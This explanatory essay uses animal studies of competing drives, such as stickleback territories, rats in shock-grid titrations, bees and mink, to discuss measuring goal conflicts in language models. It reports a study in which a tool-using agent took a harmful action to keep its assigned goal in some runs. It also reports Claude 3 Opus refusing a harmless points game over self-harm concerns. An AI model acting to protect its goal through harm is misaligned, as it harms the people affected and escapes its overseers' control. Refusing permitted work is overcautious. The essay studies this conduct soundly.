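# What animal studies of competing drives teach about detecting goal conflicts in AI models

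## What is a conflict between goals, in an animal and in a language model?

Animals often have reason to do two things they cannot do at once. A hungry bird at a feeder also has to watch for hawks, and a fish guarding a nest can fight a rival or flee from it, but not both. Over the past century, researchers in animal behaviour have developed ways to tell which of two tendencies is stronger. They make one option harder or riskier, withhold food for a set time, or watch what the animal does when the two tendencies are almost equally strong.

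Researchers now ask similar questions about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models towards several goals at once, such as finishing the user's task, telling the truth and avoiding harm, and these goals sometimes conflict.

### A fish at its border, an agent at its mailbox

In spring, the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, takes a territory, builds a nest there and drives off other males. In his popular book *King Solomon's Ring* (1952), the zoologist Konrad Lorenz described what happens when two nesting males share a large tank. A male is fiercest at his own nest and less willing to fight the farther he swims from it. So the loser of a fight flees home, gains courage as he nears his nest, then turns and chases the winner back. The chases go back and forth until they settle at a line, which becomes the border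 between the two territories. At the border both fish hesitate, and each stands on its head, side-on to the other, and jabs at the bottom of the tank.

Lorenz gave no counts, but his colleague Niko Tinbergen ran experiments. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, reported that a male stickleback who sees a rival's red belly attacks if he is inside his own territory and flees if he is outside it. He placed model fish in more than 20 occupied territories, and the owners attacked red-bellied models much more intensely than silvery ones. He then removed the owner and left a model in the empty territory. Neighbours normally invade at once, but a red model slowed them appreciably, while a silvery one made almost no difference. Later researchers have found the colour rule too simple. *Three-spined sticklebacks recognize familiar individuals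 by facial recognition* cites work in which red did not always provoke attack and fish sometimes attacked without it. This criticism does not affect the finding that a male's response depends on where he is.

An observer at the tank can record positions, postures and the order of the chases. The observer has to infer a fish's readiness to attack or to flee, mostly from what the same fish does on either side of the line.

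*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) studies what it calls a goal-harm conflict in an agent, a language model that can use software tools over several steps. Jaipersaud and Creager gave the agent a goal and a simulated mailbox. Facts scattered through the messages imply that the agent will lose its goal unless it does something harmful. It can either call a tool that carries out the harm or close the task as declined. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which has published the model's weights so anyone can run it.

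An observer of a language model agent can see far more than Lorenz did. The record holds every message the agent opened, every tool call it made and every word it wrote, and a researcher with a copy of the model can also store each number it computes. But none of those numbers is labelled "goal". The agent's behaviour can also mislead. In 1,880 runs it took the harmful action 2.8% of the time, but this doesn't show that it readily put avoiding harm first, because in 84% of the runs it never got as far as choosing between harm and refusal. These percentages are approximate, because another language model sorted the runs and its labels matched those of one of the researchers in 25 of the 30 checked by hand.

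### Drive, goal and the quantity in the middle

A drive is an internal state, inferred from behaviour, that makes an animal more ready for one kind of action, such as feeding or fleeing. Macmillan's textbook chapter *General Principles of Motivation* gives the usual reason for inferring a change in drive. An animal will work harder, or accept more discomfort, to reach the same end at some times than at others. If its surroundings have stayed the same, something inside the animal must have changed.

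Psychologists call a quantity of this kind an intervening variable. Researchers infer it rather than observe it, because it links several causes to several effects. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* describes the two sets of operations on which the concept rests. The experimenter first establishes the drive, for instance by depriving the animal of food for a set number of hours, and then measures some class of behaviour. The American psychologist Clark Hull wrote the link between deprivation and drive as D = f(h), where D is the drive, h is the hours of deprivation, and f is a function whose shape he left for experiments to determine.

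Inferring a middle term, such as hunger, reduces the number of links a researcher has to establish between the causes of feeding and their effects. Three causes of feeding are hours without food, the sight of food, and lost body weight, and three effects are speed of approach, amount eaten, and effort or discomfort tolerated. Linking each cause directly to each effect requires nine links. If the causes all act through hunger, there are only six, three from the causes to hunger and three from hunger to the effects. With ten causes and ten effects, the number drops from a hundred to twenty.

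This simpler explanation is scientific because it could turn out to be wrong. If one quantity lies behind all three effects, anything that raises it should raise all of them. Suppose a longer fast made rats eat more but did not make them put up with more to get food. A single "hunger" could not explain both measures, and the researcher would have to split it or give it up. An explanation that inferred hunger only from eating, then used hunger to explain the eating, could never fail in this way.

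Using an intervening variable also doesn't require assuming a particular mechanism. Lorenz wrote of a blocked instinct finding an "outlet", and Tinbergen's own theory of instinct used a hydraulic machine as an analogy. *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020) reports that critics found little physiological credibility in this approach, and that Tinbergen largely conceded the point. Researchers can still infer a drive from behaviour without accepting the hydraulic model.

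The corresponding term for language models is "goal", meaning an outcome that a model's outputs tend to promote across varied situations, whether it comes from the prompt or from training. Using the term does not imply that the model has feelings. The most important part of the definition is "across varied situations", because a single refusal is too little evidence of a goal. If a model declines to deceive a customer, a colleague and a supervisor, in different words and with different tools available, then avoiding deception is a reasonable candidate for a goal. The logic is the same as for drive, with prompts and training as the causes and answers, wording and tool calls as the effects.

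A goal conflict occurs when two goals are both active and no available action fully serves both. A natural test of whether a goal is active is whether it would shape the output if nothing opposed it. A male stickleback's drives to attack and to flee both pass the equivalent test, because he attacks freely at his own nest and flees when he is far from it.

### Three types of conflict

The psychologist Kurt Lewin sorted conflicts by whether the options attract or repel. In an approach–approach conflict, both attract. Lorenz once watched a male jewel fish gathering its stray young by mouth at dusk to carry them back to the nest. The fish seized a piece of worm, then saw a stray and took that into its mouth too, so it was holding both food to swallow and a young fish to carry home. It stood still for many seconds. Then it spat both out, ate the worm while watching the young fish, and carried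 the young fish home. The conflict ended as soon as the fish found a sequence of actions that served both drives. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates that whether a conflict exists depends on which actions are available, and an experimenter can easily overlook one of those actions.

In an avoidance–avoidance conflict, an animal wants to avoid both options. A rat faces one when it has been shocked at both ends of a runway. Its best move is to leave the runway, so the experimenter has to wall it in. A language model can usually escape by declining, asking a question or passing the matter to a person. Jaipersaud and Creager needed a separate category for such responses, alongside harm and refusal.

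In an approach–avoidance conflict, the same thing both attracts and repels the animal. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Key concepts from Lorenz on fundamentals of ethology* (2013) give the example of a goose offered food from a human hand. The stickleback at the border of its territory faces a similar conflict, because one rival provokes both attack and flight.

Lewin held that people find avoidance–avoidance conflicts harder to resolve than approach–approach ones, and later research supported him. *Emotional context in decision-making* (2024) reports that Maya Enisman and Tali Kleiman of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem dispute this as a general law. They ran five studies, and in four of them people faced both types of conflict in either a positive or a negative emotional setting. In their abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, they argue that the difficulty depends on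 whether the type of conflict matches the setting.

This point matters more for language models, because even the type of conflict can depend on how the case is described. The mailbox agent's harmful action keeps its goal and does damage, which makes the case an approach–avoidance conflict. But if we describe the same case as a choice between losing the goal and doing the damage, it becomes avoidance–avoidance. A rat on a runway gets the same shock however anyone describes it, whereas a language model receives only the description. So a researcher who wants to compare a model's conflicts with an animal's has to treat the wording as part of the experiment.

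### How a language model comes to have several goals

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. If a question has two permitted answers, A and B, the logit margin is the logit of A minus the logit of B. It measures how strongly the model favors one answer over the other just before it answers, which the written answer alone doesn't show. Counting only these two answers, a margin of d gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 2 gives about 88%, and a margin of −2 gives about 12%.

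Many models also write a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before answering. The trace is part of the model's output, so it can omit or misdescribe what led to the answer. The model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that it computes for each token. An activation vector is a direction in that activity associated with a concept, such as refusal. Researchers can measure the activity along that direction to see how active the concept is. Steering means adding or subtracting such a vector from the internal activity and observing how the behaviour changes.

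Developers shape a model's goals in several stages. In pretraining, they train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This gives it knowledge and the ability to continue almost any kind of writing, including writing by and about people with many different goals. Developers then train it on feedback. People or other models compare its answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Raters may reward helpfulness in one batch of comparisons and caution in another, and the two may conflict in a new case. Safety training targets categories of harmful behaviour such as deception and coercion, as Jaipersaud and Creager note. Some developers also write down principles for the model and train it to produce answers that fit them.

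A model gets further goals when people use it. A company that builds a product on a model usually writes a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to set out the model's role and rules. The user's request then adds another goal.

These layers can conflict. For example, a phone company's system prompt might instruct its chatbot to keep customers from cancelling, while feedback training has favoured helpful and truthful answers. When a customer asks for the quickest way to cancel, pointing to the cancellation page would go against the company's instruction, and inventing a waiting period would deceive the customer and fail to help them. The chatbot could also answer plainly and add a discount offer, which would partly serve both goals. This is a goal conflict provided that both goals are active, which we can't tell from the system prompt alone because some instructions have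 very little effect on what a model does.

### Four things that look like a goal conflict

Wavering, delay and inconsistent answers are the obvious signs of conflict, and every one of them can come from something else.

*Factual uncertainty.* A model asked whether a mushroom in a blurred photograph is safe to eat may waver between yes and no. It may have no competing goals, since the correct answer would be both safe and helpful. A clearer photograph should end the wavering. In a true goal conflict, more facts do not help in this way, and they may well sharpen the conflict by making it clearer that the model cannot fully satisfy both goals.

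*Lack of ability* can look like a conflict between goals. The MIT slides describe a dog that can see food behind a fence but cannot work out the way round. It may pace, bark, scratch at the fence or wander off. A single drive blocked by a fence is enough to produce this behaviour, though a passer-by could take it for a conflict between two drives. The mailbox agent has a similar problem. Jaipersaud and Creager kept the goals, harms and tools the same but opened the relevant messages for the agent in advance, still leaving it to infer which action would save the goal. The rate of harmful action rose from 2.8% to about 25%, so much of the apparent restraint in the original runs was a failure to find the relevant facts.

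*Misread instructions.* A user asks an agent to "clean up" a folder of customer records, meaning that it should fix the formatting, and the agent deletes half of them. The agent probably pursued one goal under a wrong reading of the request, rather than putting tidiness ahead of caution, and a clearer request would have prevented the loss. Animals make comparable mistakes. Tinbergen reported that when male sticklebacks were overfed until their bellies swelled, other males mistook them for egg-laden females and courted them. The courting males had not recognised a rival, so their behaviour is not evidence of a weak drive to attack rivals.

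*Contradictory orders with no goal behind them.* Suppose one line of a prompt requires an answer only in French and another requires one only in English. The model must break one of the orders, and it may switch languages halfway. This closely resembles a goal conflict, and it is the hardest of the four to rule out because people also use prompts to give models goals. But a goal applies more widely than an order about language, which governs little beyond the language of the reply. A model with the goal of protecting a customer's privacy, for example, should protect it in emails, database queries and casual talk, including in cases that no instruction mentions. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the situation and see whether the model's outputs still tend toward the same outcome.

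Any of the four can also occur alongside a real conflict. If an agent lacks information and also has two conflicting goals, supplying the information will remove only part of its wavering.

### Is there a conflict, which side is stronger, and by how much?

Every method for studying competing drives or goals is meant to answer at least one of these questions, but evidence that answers one may not answer the others. A simple choice test shows which drive or goal is stronger. If the stickleback attacks, the drive to attack was stronger at that spot. To measure how much stronger, the experimenter has to change something in measured steps, such as the distance from the nest, and find where the behaviour flips.

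Choices are least useful for telling whether there is a conflict at all. Suppose we rate the stickleback's readiness to attack and its readiness to flee from 0 to 10. At the border the two are equal, but they could both be 9 or both be 1. A fish with both drives at 9 is in severe conflict, while a fish with both at 1 has hardly noticed its neighbour. Either fish could attack as often as it retreats, so we have to tell them apart by the rest of their behaviour. This is why ethologists paid so much attention to the odd things animals do at such moments, like the head-standing at the border.

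The logit margin has the same limitation. A margin near zero may mean that two strong goals are pulling the answer in opposite directions, or that neither goal bears on the question and the model is choosing almost at random. To distinguish these, a researcher can remove one side of the conflict and measure again. If removing the harm from the scenario shifts the margin strongly towards the assigned goal, that goal was already active. If the margin stays near zero, probably neither goal was influencing the answer.

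## How do researchers measure what an animal will give up for something else?

In titration, researchers change one option in steps until an animal switches to the other. The term comes from chemistry, where it means adding one solution to another a little at a time until the mixture changes colour. With animals, researchers gradually make an option harder or more unpleasant to choose, for example by using a heavier door or a stronger shock.

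### Finding the price at which the choice flips

Suppose a rat can get rich food by pushing open a weighted door, or plain food by pushing a door that swings freely. The researcher changes only the weight. At each weight the rat chooses many times, and the researcher records how often it chooses the rich food. As the weight increases, this share usually falls along an S-shaped curve from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. The weight at which the curve crosses 50% is the indifference point.

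The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, and in the logistic formula it changes in a straight line with price:

log-odds of choosing A = a + b × s

Here s is the size of the penalty attached to option A, a is the log-odds of choosing A when there is no penalty, and b is the change in log-odds for each unit of penalty. If the penalty deters the animal, b is negative. At the indifference point the animal chooses A half the time, so the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. Solving a + b × s = 0 gives the penalty at that point, s = −a/b.

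As an example with invented numbers, take a = 3 and b = −0.02 per gram. The indifference point is 3/0.02, or 150 grams, and the rat's choices look like this:

| Weight on the door | Log-odds of choosing the rich food | Share of choices for the rich food |
|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 3 | 95% |
| 50 g | 2 | 88% |
| 100 g | 1 | 73% |
| 150 g | 0 | 50% |
| 200 g | −1 | 27% |
| 250 g | −2 | 12% |

Now suppose the researcher adds sugar to the rich food, repeats the series, and finds that *a* has risen to 4 while *b* is unchanged. The indifference point rises from 150 to 200 grams, so the sugar is worth 50 grams of extra door weight to this rat.

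The slope b measures how sharply an animal's choices change with the weight. A second rat with a = 6 and b = −0.04 is also indifferent at 150 grams, but at 100 grams it picks the rich food 88% of the time, compared with 73% for the first rat. The second rat is more consistent. Averaging across animals can hide such differences, which is a reason to look at each animal separately. If ten rats each switch abruptly but at ten different weights, their average will be a gentle curve that hides the sharp thresholds. If b is close to zero, the weight has little effect on the animal's choices, and −a/b is a huge, meaningless number.

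The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, applied this logic to herring gulls, which roll an egg back in when they find it just outside the nest. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, describes how Baerends's group spent twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 offering gulls pairs of dummy eggs and recording which one they took. A gull might favour one side of the nest regardless of which egg lay there. To measure this bias, Baerends placed larger and larger eggs on the neglected side until the bird chose one. The size needed to make the bird switch indicated how strongly it preferred the other side.

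Baerends could then use egg size as a scale for measuring other preferences, such as how much bigger a brown egg had to be to compete with a green one. In the 1982 monograph he edited with Rudolf Drent, gulls preferred green eggs to brown ones, dense dark speckling made an egg more appealing, and each feature added separately to the egg's appeal. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, which puts the number of painted dummies at about 200, oversimplifies the result by saying that gulls cared about shape and size and hardly at all about colour or dots. The work contributes a technique for measuring one preference in units of another, although it did not set two drives against each other, since both eggs served the same activity.

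### One price for every drive

An older approach keeps the obstacle the same and changes the reward. Warden (1931), in *Animal Motivation*, reports a project at Columbia University that tested rats in an "obstruction box". To get from the first chamber to the second, a rat had to cross a tunnel four inches wide, whose floor gave it a mild electric shock. Beyond the tunnel was food, water, a rat of the opposite sex, the rat's own litter, or a box to explore. Each rat first crossed four times without the shock and once with it, so that it had experienced both the reward and the shock before the test. The test lasted 20 minutes. After each crossing, the experimenter gave the rat a moment with the reward, then lifted it back to the start. The rat's score was the number of times it crossed.

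Mothers crossed to their litters 22.4 times on average, thirsty rats 20.4, hungry rats 18.2, rats seeking a mate 13.8, and rats with only something new to explore 6.0. Warden ranked the drives in that order. The averages for thirst, hunger and sex come from the period of deprivation, or the stage of the female's cycle, that produced the most crossings.

The evidence for the order of the top three drives is weak. Warden calculated a 70% chance that the maternal drive really exceeded thirst and a 76% chance that thirst exceeded hunger, compared with a 99% chance that hunger exceeded sex. The maternal score also depended heavily on which cage held the litter. Mothers scored 22.4 when the cage they had given birth in was attached to the apparatus, but 11.6 when the experimenters moved the litter into an unfamiliar one. The lower score would have put the maternal drive fourth, below sex, instead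 of first.

A deeper difficulty is that the reward for a crossing depended on the drive being tested. A hungry rat got a nibble of powdered food, a thirsty one got a lick at a damp nipple, and a mother got a few seconds with her litter. The experiment had no way to equate these rewards, and bigger nibbles might have changed the ranking. The scores rank only these rewards, in these amounts, at one level of shock.

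Warden's group also tried increasing the shock in steps. Four rats averaged 15.2 crossings of the grid at the standard current of 0.047 milliamperes. At the next step, 0.054 milliamperes, none of them crossed, and they kept refusing through eight or more further tests. The rats seem to have learned to fear the grid itself. Their refusal therefore reflected their earlier experience as well as that day's shock, so the tests could not establish an indifference point. Warden abandoned this method and kept the shock constant.

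### Shock, heat, danger and cold

Later researchers found deterrents that are easier to vary in steps. Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and are choosy about them. Robert Elwood and colleagues in Belfast gave crabs small shocks inside their shells and recorded whether they got out. Brown and Birch (2025) review this work in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*. Crabs were more likely to leave at higher voltages, and it took a higher voltage to drive them out if the shell was a good one or the water smelled of a predator. In the formula, voltage is what a crab must endure to stay, and a better shell or the smell of a predator raises the indifference point, which would not happen if leaving were a simple reflex triggered at a set voltage.

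In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) kept the level of heat constant and varied the reward bumblebees could get by avoiding it. They tested 41 bees, one at a time, in an arena with four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two were a different colour and held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. Each bee first foraged with every feeder at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, it foraged again with the first two feeders heated to 55 °C, which is hot enough to harm a bee.

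When all four feeders held 40% sugar, bees made half their feeding visits to the heatable pair while it was cool and 30% once it was hot, so the heat did deter them. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often bees visited the hot ones for the 40% solution. The concentration in the other feeders also affected the bees' choices more when the 40% feeders were hot than when they were cool, though the evidence for this is moderate (p = 0.039, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time). Since the temperature of the hot feeders never varied, the indifference point in this experiment is the sugar concentration in the cool feeders at which a bee divides its visits equally, which must be below 40%.

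The bees apparently made these decisions from memory. Landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 in a bee's first trip to 1.09 in its last, which suggests that the bees had stopped sampling each feeder and were choosing by colour or position. Brown and Birch mention a follow-up in which bees landed in the same pattern even when the feeders were empty at the test, although only ten bees took part. In the main experiment, the heated session always came second, so tiredness or a fuller stomach could account for some of the change between sessions. This is less of a problem for the comparison between the four sugar groups, because all of them had the sessions in the same order.

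Ecologists have run similar experiments using danger from predators. Gerbils eat seeds, and they are safer from owls under a bush than on open sand. In *Titrating food and safety in a heterogeneous environment* (1995), Burt Kotler and Leon Blaustein found that a tray of seeds in the open had to be several times richer than a tray under cover before gerbils used both equally. The extra seeds measure how much gerbils value safety, which is useful because researchers can't set the danger from an owl the way they can set the voltage of a shock.

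In *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l’aliment sur le comportement alimentaire*, Swiergiel and the physiologist Michel Cabanac (1988) made seven rats go out into air at −15 °C to eat. They wanted to see whether animals still match their intake to the energy in their food when getting a meal is unpleasant. In later work that Brown and Birch describe, Cabanac and Balasko made thirsty rats go through a tunnel to reach a drink, and changed both the temperature of the tunnel and the amount of saccharin, an artificial sweetener, in the drink. The rats drank more with each increase in warmth or sweetness.

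Balasko and Cabanac used these results to build a trade-off surface. It works like a contour map, with tunnel temperature along one edge, sweetness along the other, and height showing how much a rat drinks. Each contour line joins the combinations that produce equal drinking, so it shows how much extra sweetness makes up for extra cold. To use invented numbers, if cooling the tunnel by one degree cuts drinking by 0.2 millilitres and one more step of sweetness raises it by 0.4, then one step of sweetness offsets two degrees of cooling. The surface also let the researchers predict how much a rat would drink at a combination it had never met, which is a much better test of the surface than how well it fits the data used to build it.

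### What can spoil a titration

A titration needs a control in which the animal can get the reward without the penalty. Warden's group found that hungry rats crossed to food 24.0 times with the shock off and 11.4 times with it on, so the shock roughly halved their crossings. Without that control, the 11.4 crossings might have been mistaken for a weak interest in food. Some crossings also come from restlessness rather than pursuit of the reward. With neither shock nor food, rats still crossed 3.4 times, and females in heat crossed about 5 times with no male present, compared with 14 when there was one.

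The experiment also has to stop the animal from getting around the obstacle, which animals are good at doing. In the first version of the Columbia box, rats tried to jump over the ten inches of electrified floor, and some succeeded. The tunnel was meant to prevent this. Rhats' urine could also short-circuit the grid, until the builders redesigned it to let the drops fall through.

An animal may not mind the thing researchers assume it must put up with to get a reward. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* used a temperature that bees plainly avoided, but milder heat may not bother them. *Ambient Temperature Influences Australian Native Stingless Bee (Trigona carbonaria) Preference* describes a way to check. With the air at 33 °C, the researchers measured how much syrup bees swallowed at a 38 °C feeder and at a cooler one. The average was 2.8 microlitres at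 both. Bees at the warm feeder did not cut their meals short, so the warmth was probably not punishing them.

The same bees show why the response has to be monotonic, meaning that increasing the quantity being varied must always push the choice in the same direction. Their liking for warm nectar depended on the air temperature, so warming a feeder by a few degrees could make it more or less attractive. Baerends's gulls generally preferred bigger eggs, but they also had a weaker preference for normal-sized ones, and his group suspected that the largest dummies frightened them. If an egg's appeal rises with size and then falls, the curve can cross 50% twice, while a straight line in log-odds can cross it only once. The formula would then give only one indifference point, which could easily be wrong.

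An animal may also choose each option half the time because it can't tell them apart. *The psychophysics of sugar concentration discrimination and contrast evaluation in bumblebees* estimates that bumblebees are indifferent when two sugar concentrations differ by less than about a tenth in relative terms, although some bees showed strong preferences at smaller differences. The bees needed several hundred visits before their choices settled, so a researcher who changed the trade-off every twenty visits would have measured how fast they learned rather than what they preferred.

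Finally, the animal must have no other source of the good. A rat with a full bowl at home has little reason to cross a grid for a bit of food, even if it would go to great lengths for food when the bowl was empty. Hunger also shifts the indifference point, so a titration describes an animal in a given state, and researchers have to keep that state steady from one step to the next.

### Demand curves and the farmed mink

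People who design housing for farm animals face a practical version of this problem. A hen might like more space, a perch and something to scratch in, and a farmer who will provide only one needs to know which matters most to the hen. In *Battery hens name their price* (1983), the Oxford biologist Marian Dawkins proposed borrowing the demand curve from economics. It shows how much of a good a consumer takes at each price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount taken divided by the percentage change in price. Demand for bread is inelastic because people buy nearly as much when its price rises, whereas they are quicker to give up the cinema when tickets get more expensive. Dawkins suggested that inelastic demand could likewise separate what animals need from what they merely like.

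Elasticity has no units, so it seems to allow a comparison between grams of food and minutes in a dust bath. But Alasdair Houston, in *Demand curves and welfare* (1997), and Georgia Mason, David McFarland and Joseph Garner, in *A demanding task* (1998), argued that it can rank goods in the wrong order. In an invented example, a mink visits a pool 40 times a day when the door weighs 250 grams and 20 times when it weighs 500. It visits a toy twice a day at either weight. Doubling the weight halves the pool visits, an elasticity of −0.5, while the elasticity for the toy is 0. By Dawkins's test the toy is the necessity, even though at the heavier weight the mink lifts a total of 10 kilograms a day for the pool and 1 kilogram for the toy.

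One alternative is to record the greatest effort the animal will make to reach the resource. Another is consumer surplus, which adds up, over all the visits, the difference between the most effort the animal would have made for each visit and the effort it did make. Both measures handle the toy correctly, but they still depend on what counts as one visit, and animals can change how much they do in each. Cabanac's group found that rats with a cold tunnel between them and their food ate larger meals less often. Jonathan Cooper and Mason saw much the same in mink, which responded to heavier doors by making fewer visits and staying longer. An observer who counted only visits would wrongly conclude that these animals had lost interest, when they had reduced their effort by getting more from each visit.

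Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough used this method in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001). They gave 16 mink access to seven extra compartments, each behind a door that the researchers could make heavier. One held a pool of water, others held things such as toys or a second nest site, and one was empty to control for exploration. The mink pushed through heavier doors to reach the pool than to reach any other compartment. When the researchers shut them out of it for a day, their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose about as much as when they went without food. Cortisol is a separate measure from door-pushing or visits, and both measures indicated that the pool was important to the mink. This is more convincing than a refinement of either measure would have been.

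### Is there a common currency?

An animal that will endure cold for a sweet drink, or risk danger for seeds, may be converting them all into one quantity and comparing the totals. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that this quantity is pleasure. On this account, a rat in the cold keeps drinking for as long as the experience is pleasant on balance. As evidence, Cabanac and his colleagues cited the smooth trade-offs in rats, along with places in the brain where electrical stimulation is rewarding and the animal never seems to get enough of it. A signal for food should fade as the animal fills up, so this one may represent reward in general. They later looked for trade-offs in iguanas, goldfish and trout.

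Cabanac measured pleasure in animals by what they choose, which makes one step of the argument circular. If choice is the only measure, then saying that a rat chose the sweet drink because it was more pleasant only repeats that the rat chose it. Human subjects can also report how pleasant something is. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) lists experiments in which people balanced cold against exertion, sweetness against sourness, and cold against money. According to the paper, the evidence that similar trade-offs in animals involve pleasure and pain is inconclusive, which seems right.

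In *The common currency for behavioral decisions* (1986), John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed a different unit for comparing actions, expected future offspring, which applies to every action whatever its purpose. Let W(u) be the number of offspring an animal can expect if it does action u now and behaves as well as possible afterwards. The cost of u is the highest available W minus W(u). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a gerbil can expect 2.0 offspring if it feeds now and 1.9 if it hides. Hiding then has a cost of 0.1 offspring. If the gerbil is close to starving, hiding might leave it with only 0.5 expected offspring, so the cost of hiding is much larger even though the owl is no less dangerous.

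This is a claim about what natural selection favours, and an animal can satisfy it without calculating anything. Brown and Birch give the example of parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids and have to decide when to leave one patch of hosts to look for another. Some species leave with a probability that depends on how many hosts they have met in the patch, and this fixed rule comes close to the best possible trade-off where the wasps live.

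A currency can also be much narrower than pleasure or offspring. Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023), in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*, had bees choose between artificial flowers that were slippery and hard to handle and others with weaker nectar. They measured the energy involved and found that the bees' choices fitted the rate of energy gain (net energy per second), not efficiency (net energy per unit of energy spent). The two measures can favour different flowers. In a made-up example, one flower yields 10 joules for 1 joule of effort in 5 seconds, and another yields 4 joules for 0.2 joules of effort in 4 seconds. The first has the higher rate (1.8 joules per second against 0.95), but the second has the higher efficiency (19 against 9). Where an account like this works, pleasure isn't needed to explain the exchange rate.

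The smooth trade-offs rule out a strict order of priority, in which a rat attends to the cold until it is warm enough and only then notices the taste. Brown and Birch contrast the saccharin results with much older studies of shock and eating, in which animals seemed to stop caring about one thing once the other passed a certain level. Warden's four rats, which went from 15 crossings to none in a single step, seem to fit this threshold pattern better.

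But a smooth surface does not show that the animal converts warmth and sweetness into a common unit. The surface would look the same if each acted directly on drinking. Its contour lines would still give an exchange rate, because any smooth surface has contour lines. Even the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, crosses a harmful barrier more readily when the smell of food is stronger.

A harder test of whether the rat uses a single scale needs at least three goods. If one step of sweetness offsets either two degrees of cold or 30 grams of weight on a door, then two degrees of cold ought to offset 30 grams. A researcher can measure that last rate directly. If it is near 30, a single scale is a good explanation for all three results, just as a single hunger was when it linked several causes to several effects. If it is 80, the rat does not have one fixed scale. The Groningen gull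 work goes some way towards this test, since the effects of size, colour and speckling did add up, but all three are features of an egg and provide little evidence of how an animal trades food against safety.

There are also reasons to expect the exchange rates to shift. Simon Brown has argued that pain may make trade-offs harder by drawing an animal's attention away from its other needs. He doubts that even humans have a common currency in what they feel. In people, pain does disrupt simple tasks such as telling high tones from low ones, and people in pain overvalue immediate relief. Brown and Birch predict that if heat a bee is feeling holds its attention more than heat it remembers, a bee already sitting on a hot feeder should need more sugar to stay than it would have needed to land there when it was only remembering the heat.

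## Can a language model's goals be weighed against each other in the same way?

Researchers can run a titration on a language model by stating a penalty in the prompt, in place of Warden's electrified floor. They can then raise the penalty by changing a word or a number. This avoids several problems of animal work, because a model that starts afresh on every trial does not get tired or full and cannot learn to fear the apparatus. But the model only reads about the penalty, and a description of a shock may not affect its behavior the way a real shock affects an animal's.

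### A game with stated pain and pleasure

The most direct application of the animal work is a 2024 paper, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, in which Geoff Keeling and colleagues gave a simple game to nine models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Cohere. The model had to answer 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points, with the stated goal of getting as many as possible. In one version, the prompt added that choosing 3 would bring momentary pain, and in another that choosing 2 would bring momentary pleasure. The researchers graded the pain and pleasure with numbers from 1 to 10, and separately with eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. They ran each prompt 50 times.

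In control runs that mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time. So they could all play the game, and the added sentence must have caused any later move away from 3.

Keeling and colleagues fitted the same logistic formula that describes a rat pushing a weighted door, and reported the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 0.2 means that each extra step of pain cuts the odds of choosing 3 to a fifth of what they were. In the earlier notation it is e^b, where b is the change in log-odds for each unit of penalty. These are the results for the numerical scales:

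| Model | Odds ratio per step of pain | Odds ratio per step of pleasure | Did most answers switch as intensity rose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | no effect | for pain |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.41 | for both |
| Command R+ | 0.23 | 0.38 | for both |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 0.34 | no |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | 0.42 | 0.73 | no |
| LLaMA 3.1-8b | 0.90 | none reported | no |
| Claude 3 Opus | no effect | 0.44 | no |
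| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no effect | no effect | no |
| PaLM 2 | no effect | no effect | no |

If a model's odds of choosing 3 are 10 to 1 (a 91% probability), one more step of pain would lower them to 0.6 to 1 (38%) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 9 to 1 (90%) for LLaMA 3.1-8b.

A model's slope can be steep even when its indifference point falls outside the scale. GPT-4o mini responded strongly to each step of pain, but it already avoided the pain in most runs at level 1, so the researchers would have needed milder pain to find where it switched. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 gave up the points to avoid even the mildest pain, but almost never gave them up for any level of pleasure.

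Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training explains much of this rigidity. The best evidence comes from Claude 3 Opus, which refused to play in more than three quarters of the runs when the prompt threatened "extremely intense" pain. In one reply, it objected to encouraging self-harm even hypothetically. It seems to have been applying a rule about harmful content more than weighing pain against points. The researchers counted refusals together with choices of 1 or 2, as moves away from the highest score. That is reasonable for testing whether the model gave up points, but it combines accepting a lower score with leaving the experiment, which Warden's rats could not do.

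The verbal scales also failed the requirement that each step shift the choice in the same direction. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain, but went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". It also gave up points more often for "extremely mild" pleasure than for "mild" pleasure. Keeling and colleagues think some models did not distinguish between the phrases as intended. The word "extremely" may have affected the choice more than the word after it.

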